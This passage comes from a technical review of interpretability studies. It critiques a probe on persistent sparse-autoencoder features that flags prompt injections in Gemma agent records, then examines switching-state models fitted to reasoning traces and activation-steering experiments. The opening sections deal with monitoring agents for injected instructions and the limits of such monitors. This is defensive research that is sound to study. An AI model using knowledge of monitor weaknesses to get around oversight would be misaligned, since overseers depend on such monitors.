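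At the upper limit of λ = 0.999, a running value keeps 70% of its size after 350 tokens even without new evidence. The probe could therefore have read the injection from the SAE's memory after every trace of it had vanished from Gemma. Whether this happened depends on the values of λ that training produced.

| λ | Example | Tokens to lose half | Left after 50 tokens | Left after 350 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
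| 0.77 | Slow Gemma feature for self-acceptance | 2.7 | Under 0.01% | About 0 |
| 0.918 | Slow Gemma feature for cosmology | 8.1 | 1.4% | About 0 |
| 0.993 | For comparison | 99 | 70% | 9% |
| 0.999 | Upper limit | 693 | 95% | 70% |

The paper's five examples from the slowest 1% in Gemma all have λ between 0.77 and 0.92. Features like these would have lost the original signal long before 350 tokens. A few of the other 159 could be close to the limit, and a probe might rely on them, so it would be worth publishing the distribution of λ among the features the probe weights most. Unless such features exist, the SAE's memory alone cannot explain the result.

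More likely, later activations keep supplying weak evidence and the slow features average it. With λ = 0.918, the running value reduces independent noise about as much as averaging 23 tokens would. If a score at one token separates the two kinds of run with 55% accuracy, its average over 23 independent tokens would reach about 73%. In that case, the slow features reduce noise but are not where the persistence is.

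It could lie in Gemma, which can use the injected text at every later token. Or it could lie in the records, if an agent that notices an injection later mentions it or behaves differently. Two changes to the experiment would separate these explanations. Setting every running value to zero just after the untrusted text would remove the tool's memory, so if the signal returned within a few dozen tokens, it would have to come from later activations. Deleting the injected text from what Gemma reads, while keeping everything after it, would then show how much the later text reveals on its own.

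### What the intervention tests

The team also tested whether the slow features influence Gemma's judgement. They cut each record at various distances after the untrusted text and asked Gemma to answer yes or no on whether to flag it. They built a single direction from the 128 features with the largest probe weights. They added it to the activation at the last token of the question, subtracted it in a second run, and measured the change in Gemma's preference for "yes". The direction from the slow features had the largest effect, which was positive at every distance. Directions from fast features and ordinary SAEs had effects that were near zero or negative.

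This test could have failed, and its result shows that the direction is connected to Gemma's answer, but not that anything lasted for 350 tokens. The researchers add the same direction at the question, whatever the distance, so the effect doesn't depend on what Gemma or the SAE has kept. To test for a lasting signal, they could remove the part of the activation that already lies along that direction and see whether Gemma becomes less likely to flag injections.

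Gemma's answers were also barely better than chance to begin with. Its preference for "yes" scored 0.51 at telling injected records from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing such answers therefore falls short of improving a monitor.

The team also acknowledges that, although the intervention changes the monitor's answer, they have not established that it would affect what the original agent does. They add that each feature has one fixed λ, so the SAE cannot reset a feature when its subject ends or let one feature influence another.

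### Averaging added afterwards

If slow features mainly reduce noise, an analyst might get the same benefit by averaging the features of an ordinary SAE. The team tested this on Gemma, using MMLU subjects rather than prompt injections. They kept the ordinary SAE's token-level features, averaged them over time and refitted the reconstruction. They then trained probes to identify the subject at each token of joined texts, and tested the probes on new documents. The last two columns use the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

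| Features | Variance explained | Subject score, 1% of features | Subject score, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Averaged, λ = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Averaged, λ = 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Averaged, λ = 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Averaged, λ learned afterwards | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest features first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
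| Persistent SAE, random order | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The researchers conclude that the persistent SAE outperforms all versions with averaging added afterwards. Its one clear advantage is that its slowest 1% of features identify the subject almost as well as the whole dictionary. An analyst can find those features without labels, and noise could not produce a good score on new documents.

For tracking a subject with all the features, though, plain averaging with λ = 0.9 does better, at 0.91 against 0.83. It reconstructs activations badly, but monitoring doesn't require reconstruction. Plain averaging also does better with a random 1% of features. The version that learned λ afterwards was also at a disadvantage because the team fitted it with three passes over 890,000 tokens, while the persistent SAE had about 500 million.

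The prompt-injection study's baselines include ordinary and temporal SAEs but no averaged version of either. Averaging the ordinary features with λ = 0.9 would leave almost none of the original signal after 350 tokens. If a probe on those averages still detected injections, the evidence would therefore have to come from Gemma's later activations, and finding it would not require a special SAE.

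## Switching states fitted to reasoning traces

A slow feature can be useful to a monitor even if the language model holds no lasting state. Some researchers go further and argue that a model writing a chain of thought moves between a few internal states, each lasting several sentences, and that training a model to reason reorganises these states. They fit switching linear models, the kind neuroscientists used on the mouse hypothalamus, to one activation per sentence. The fitted states often last a long time, but this persistence could come from the text, which also tends to stay at one stage, such as calculating or checking, for several sentences. The published controls do not rule out this explanation.

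### Four regimes at the sentence level

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence while eight language models worked through benchmark questions. They used PCA to reduce each activation to 40 dimensions, which kept about half of the variance. A single linear rule explained 51% of the variance in the next sentence's activation. The rule's errors seemed to form clusters, so they fitted a switching model with four states, which explained 68% on held-out traces. They define the state probabilities from past sentences only but name the forward-backward algorithm for computing them, and its backward pass uses later sentences. If they kept that pass, each prediction was based indirectly on the sentence being predicted.

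The way the team prepared the data also made distinct clusters more likely to appear. They dropped the smallest changes between sentences, which removes some of the gradual movement, and pooled eight language models that follow different rules. A switching model fitted to Llama 2 70B on maths problems explained 73% of the variance in Llama but 48% in Mistral 7B, so some of the four states could correspond to different language models. With about 9,800 traces and 40,000 transitions, the average trace has only about four transitions, too few to show much about how long a state lasts.

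In another experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misinformation into longer chains of thought and measured the probability the model assigned to a false claim at each step. The probability was usually near 0 or 1, which suggested separate factual and misinformed states. But a gradual change can also produce this pattern, because probability changes slowly near 0 and 1 when log-odds change at a constant rate. If the log-odds rise steadily from −6 to 6, the probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8 for 77% of the time.

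### Base models and reasoning models

Harrasse and colleagues compare four base models with versions trained to reason. Three of these versions are distilled, meaning they learned by imitating text from another model, DeepSeek-R1. The fourth is QwQ-32B. The problems come from GSM8K (school maths), SVAMP (simple word problems), MATH-500 (competition maths) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects).

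The team took one layer's activation at the last token of each sentence. They trained the contrastive encoder CEBRA on pairs of adjacent sentences and fitted a switching linear model to its output.

One analysis fixed the number of states at five and used only the GSM8K problems that both models in a pair had solved. For Qwen-14B, the mean segment length grew from 2.86 sentences in the base model to 8.65 in the reasoning model. When the number of states was selected by BIC, however, Qwen-14B's average self-transition probability was 0.78 before reasoning training and 0.77 after. The table gives the BIC results, averaged over the four benchmarks.

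| Model | States in use (K) | Self-transition probability (p) | Distance from uniform switching | p − 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, base | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama-8B, reasoning | 4.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B, base | 2.60 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 5.30 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B, base | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-14B, reasoning | 5.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
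| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 5.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 5.59 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The team's theorem about duplicate states helps explain why the two analyses disagree. On GSM8K, BIC chose an average of 3.6 states for the base version of Qwen-14B and 6.6 for the reasoning version. Fixing the number at five gives the base model more states than it needs, which can split its segments, and forces the reasoning model to merge some of its states. Both changes make the reasoning model look more persistent by comparison. When BIC chose the number, the base model was more persistent on this benchmark (0.81 against 0.75), as it was in 4 of the 16 combinations of model pair and benchmark.

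Using BIC to choose the number of states also biases the comparison, because reasoning models tend to write much longer traces and BIC can select more states when there are more observations. Trace length also limits segment length, since a six-sentence solution cannot contain an eight-sentence segment. A fairer comparison would take the same number of consecutive sentences from each model and report persistence for every number of states.

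Harrasse and colleagues call the change in transition structure their most consistent result. They measure how far each row of the transition matrix is from uniform, where every next state is equally likely, and the reasoning model scored higher in all four pairs. But if a state continues with probability p and each of the other states follows with a probability below 1/K, where K is the number of states, the distance from uniform is exactly p − 1/K. The last column shows that this formula reproduces all eight reported values to within 0.02. The measure therefore rises with the number of states and the length of stays, and contains almost no information about which state follows which. For Qwen-14B, the "more differentiated" transitions reflect a larger number of states.

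Switching also improved prediction over a single linear rule more in the base models. This held in all six pairs of results listed for GSM8K and MATH-500, with an average gain of 0.080 of the variance for the base models compared with 0.048. The linear rule may already predict reasoning traces well, which would leave less to gain. When the team fine-tuned Llama-8B on 100,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the number of states rose early in training but the self-transition probability fell. They suggest that persistence may need longer training. Their discussion is therefore more cautious than their title, and describes a broad reorganisation instead of a uniform increase in persistence.

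### What each control excludes

The results for Qwen-14B on GSM8K show how the main controls turned out.

| Analysis | Measure | Base | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems both models solved | Mean segment (sentences) | 2.86 | 8.65 |
| True sentence order | Mean segment (sentences) | 3.20 | 7.98 |
| Shuffled sentence order | Mean segment (sentences) | 1.96 | 3.04 |
| Encoder trained on adjacent pairs | Self-transition probability | 0.74 | 0.82 |
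| Encoder trained on random pairs | Self-transition probability | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Reasoning models solve more problems, so the longer states might only reflect success. Comparing only the problems that both models solved rules out that explanation for the two Qwen pairs on GSM8K, with over 1,000 problems per pair. The traces can still differ in length or style.

Shuffling the sentences shortened the segments in nearly every case, and the gap between reasoning and base models was larger in the true order for all 12 combinations tested. Sentence order therefore matters, but slow drift would produce this result as well as switching would. The team shuffled the series after encoding it, so the control removes both the smoothness the encoder added and any that was there before.

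After shuffling, the reasoning model's segments still average 3.04 sentences, whereas random order would give a mean of 1.25 if a trace used five states equally often. Either one state dominates many traces, or the switching model's bias toward staying in the same state has smoothed over the changes. A state that dominates a whole trace may represent the kind of problem rather than a stage of reasoning.

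After shuffling, the switching model also predicted worse than a single linear rule, which the team takes as further evidence that the states depend on order. This is odd because a switching model can match a single linear rule by using the same rule in every state. One possible reason is that the score uses each sentence's state to predict the next sentence, which fails when the order is random. The drop would then be a second measure of persistence and add little to the first.

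To test the encoder more directly, the team trained it on random pairs of non-adjacent sentences from the same trace instead of adjacent pairs, then fitted the switching model to the sentences in their true order. For the Qwen-14B base model, the self-transition probability fell from 0.74 to 0.50, so the encoder had supplied a good part of its persistence. Over all 12 combinations, the average fell by 0.08 for base models and 0.03 for reasoning models. The reasoning model still had the higher probability in every combination, so pairing adjacent sentences doesn't explain the gap, although the gap was only 0.01 for Qwen-14B on MATH-500.

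Random pairs still impose a kind of persistence. Because both sentences in a pair come from the same trace, the encoder learns to represent sentences from the same trace similarly, so a trace tends to stay in one state. PCA avoids this because it uses no pairs. The team reports that the difference between base and reasoning models broadly remained with PCA, but the states were fragmented and only weakly persistent. This suggests that the long segments depend heavily on the encoder, though the difference between the models may not.

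The team justifies the encoder with a mathematical condition for when it should predict better than PCA. Reasoning models met the condition in 16 of 24 cases and base models in 4 of 16, so the choice of encoder may favour the reasoning models. The condition also compares two upper bounds on the error, and a lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower error.

Varying the prior on transitions from 0 to 5 changed the number of states in use by at most 0.10 and the distance from uniform by at most 0.0093. The table for this test omits the self-transition probability p, which is the quantity most relevant to persistence, but the distance is roughly p − 1/K, so p probably moved by no more than about 0.02. This rules out the prior's pseudo-counts as the source of the long states, but not the learned p. To test that, the team could fit the same linear rules without a transition matrix, so that each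 sentence gets its state independently, and count the segments again.

Two further tests have similar limits. In the first, the team kept the fitted rules but assigned them to the wrong states, and prediction became much worse. The same would happen if a smooth curve were cut into four pieces, each fitted with a straight line, and the lines were swapped, because the line for one piece is wrong for the others. In the second, the team found that the transition matrices for three of the benchmarks had a similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means identical. But two four-state systems that both stay in their current state with probability 0.8 would have a similarity of 0.88 on this measure, even if one always moved through its states in a fixed cycle and the other picked its next state at random.

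### Stages in the text itself

The simplest rival explanation is that reasoning models write text that stays at one stage for longer. This is plausible because those models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1's text. Harrasse and colleagues also had a language model label each sentence's stage from its wording, and the labels lined up with the fitted states. In the Qwen-1.5B reasoning model, one state contained 78% of the expressions of uncertainty and 68% of the self-checking. The team calls this functional specialisation, but it also suggests that a reader could predict many of the states from the text.

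In *PRISM*, Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026) measured how long reasoning stages last, using only the text. They split traces from four reasoning models at blank lines, and a language model labelled each step as setup, analysis, verification or final answer. An analysis step was followed by another analysis step with probability 0.715, and a verification step by another verification step with probability 0.438. The average probability of staying in the same stage, weighted by how common each stage is, was 0.58, compared with 0.34 for steps in random order.

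These steps are longer than sentences, averaging 34 tokens, or perhaps two sentences, in one of the team's settings. If both sentences in a step share a stage, the chance of staying in that stage from one sentence to the next is 1 − 0.42/2, or 0.79. When Harrasse and colleagues fitted five states to their reasoning models, the self-transition probabilities were between 0.73 and 0.85. The stages in the text could therefore last about as long as the states fitted to the activations, although the models and problems differ.

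Chang and colleagues also show that changing the prompt can change persistence without training. Adding "Be concise" reduced the self-transition probability of analysis from 0.636 to 0.549 in one model on one benchmark. A difference in writing style between base and reasoning models could have a similar effect.

The stages also follow a regular order. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025), which labels episodes from text, describes three phases: reading and planning, then carrying out the plan, then a surge of checking before the answer. Text with this order would produce a path through the activations that passes from an initial cluster to a final one.

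Activations do contain more information than the words of the current passage. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify eight reasoning operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier given only the passage's position in the trace scored 0.718, where 0.5 is chance. One given the passage's word counts scored 0.849, and one given the activations scored 0.937. Word counts therefore account for about four fifths of the activation classifier's improvement over chance. They also omit word order and everything before the passage, whereas an activation can reflect all the earlier text. A stronger baseline would be a separate language model given the trace up to the same point.

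The choice of baseline matters in related work on whether a trace will succeed. According to *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), activations from the first step predict the correctness of the final answer with a score of 0.787, which is 0.197 above a classifier that sees only the step's words. A signal present from the first step to the last would look like a lasting state, but it could also be the difficulty of the question, which the network has read and the word classifier has not. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil and Belkhiter (2026) tried to find the step at which a trace goes wrong, and none of their probes located it more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the trace. State boundaries should also have to outperform a rule of that kind.

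The most direct test would be to run the base model on the reasoning model's traces and fit the switching model to the base model's activations. If the states lasted as long as the reasoning model's, the text would be enough to explain their duration. If they were much shorter, reasoning training would have changed something inside the network that affects persistence.

### Stable phases from another encoder

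Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, come closest to an independent replication, though with a different method. They trained an encoder on activations recorded while GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, solved maths problems. At each token the encoder produces 128 numbers, and a second network predicts the next 128 from them. They then sorted the outputs into 12 groups without using a hidden Markov model.

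The groups stayed the same over long spans and changed at sensible points, such as the move from algebra to checking candidate values. When the team clustered raw activations, PCA scores or SAE features from the same layer, the labels switched often. They conclude that the stable phases are specific to their encoder and do not arise from clustering in general. But this also means that much of the stability comes from the encoder. A loss that rewards predictability favours quantities that change slowly, and because the encoder takes all earlier activations as input, it can itself carry information forward.

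The team's test with known boundaries is more persuasive. They ran a smaller model, Pythia 160M, on texts with inserted changes of scene, such as from a soccer goal to a rainstorm. The encoder's output was similar within a scene and changed sharply between scenes, whereas a four-token average blurred the boundaries, so the encoder is doing more than averaging. But the persistence could come from the text, as it could with the joined passages that Bhalla and colleagues used.

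The team also asked language models to reconstruct the course of each solution from the sequence of groups, and other models rated how well the reconstructions matched a description based on the text. The groups scored 5.74 out of 10, compared with 4.86 for temporal SAE features and 3.52 for ordinary SAE features. A high score means the groups follow what is visible in the text, so we cannot tell from it whether they reflect a state inside the network or summarize the writing.

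Other work finds differences in reasoning activations without assuming discrete, lasting states. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses SAEs to find directions for distinct behaviours and can amplify or suppress those behaviours. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports a pattern across layers and time that is stronger in reasoning models than in others, but its interventions do not isolate a single cause. Reasoning training may well change how activations evolve, even if a few switching states describe the change poorly.

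### Steering a base model

Harrasse and colleagues also tried to make base models reason better by pushing their activations. Every 20 tokens, they passed the base model's activation through the reasoning model's encoder and found the nearest state. They then looked up the most likely next state in the reasoning model's transition matrix, calculated how favouring that state would change the predicted activation, and pushed the base model's activation in that direction.

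When states usually continue, the most likely next state is the current one, so in most cases the method pushes the base model to stay in the state it is already nearest to. The size of the push is also nearly fixed, because the formula rescales the direction to a length of 8 for any activation with a length of at least 10. Even a tiny predicted difference therefore becomes a full-sized push.

The team tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, so the results table lists the score without steering as zero. With steering, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 across the table's six combinations of model and benchmark.

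That zero covers only the old attempts, and the base model might still solve the problem if it tried again. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, and the problem would then be included in the test as one the model cannot solve.

| Chance of solving the problem per attempt | Chance of eight failures | Chance of a success in eight new attempts |
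|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 2% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The expected score without steering depends on how hard the selected problems are. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 before the selection, the base model would solve 47% of the selected problems at least once in eight new attempts. Five of the six steered scores are below that. The real problems may be harder than this assumes, particularly those from MATH-500, so steering could still have helped. But the paper reports no new unsteered attempts on the same problems, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

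It also reports no control with a random direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows that such a control can matter. One random direction changed the share of outputs in a category by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two steering strengths. The intended directions had effects of 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, so the random effect doesn't explain that result. The reasoning experiment could easily add a push of length 8 in a random direction. A random push might help simply by making the eight attempts more varied.

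Another drawback of testing only on failures is that steering can raise the score but never lower it. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by comparing each model's accuracy with and without steering on all 500 problems in MATH-500. One of the steering vectors it tests raises accuracy from 60.8% to just 61.0%.

A signal can also track reasoning well without helping to improve it. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle in which they could calculate, after every move, whether the target was still reachable. By the end of a trace, linear probes predicted whether the final answer was correct with a score of about 0.94, but none of the directions the team found consistently improved the model's reasoning.

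The states of Harrasse and colleagues may be more useful in practice for choosing between partial solutions. The team generated four partial solutions to each problem, scored them partly by how much time they spent in states associated with failure, and continued the best one. This method, combined with some new attempts and a fixed rule for picking the final answer, beat majority voting in 11 of 12 combinations, by 4.5 percentage points on average. The improvement is easier to trust than the steering result because the team ran the baseline this time. But an ordinary probe for correctness might work as well, since the method needs only a signal that predicts failure.

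Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered GPT-OSS-20B towards a group associated with resolving ambiguity, and the expected behaviour appeared in 30 of 33 new prompts, compared with 20 of 33 when steering used SAE features at the same layer. In another example, the model normally added the numbers from 1 to 11 one by one. When steered briefly at the start towards a group for recalling formulas, it used n(n + 1)/2 instead.

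This resembles the brief pushes that neuroscientists gave to the hypothalamus, except that a language model writes down the result. Once the formula is written, the model can read it at every later token, so the effect can last without any lasting internal state. Researchers could check this by running the unsteered model over the steered model's text. If the two models' activations matched from the formula onwards, the text alone would explain why the effect lasted.
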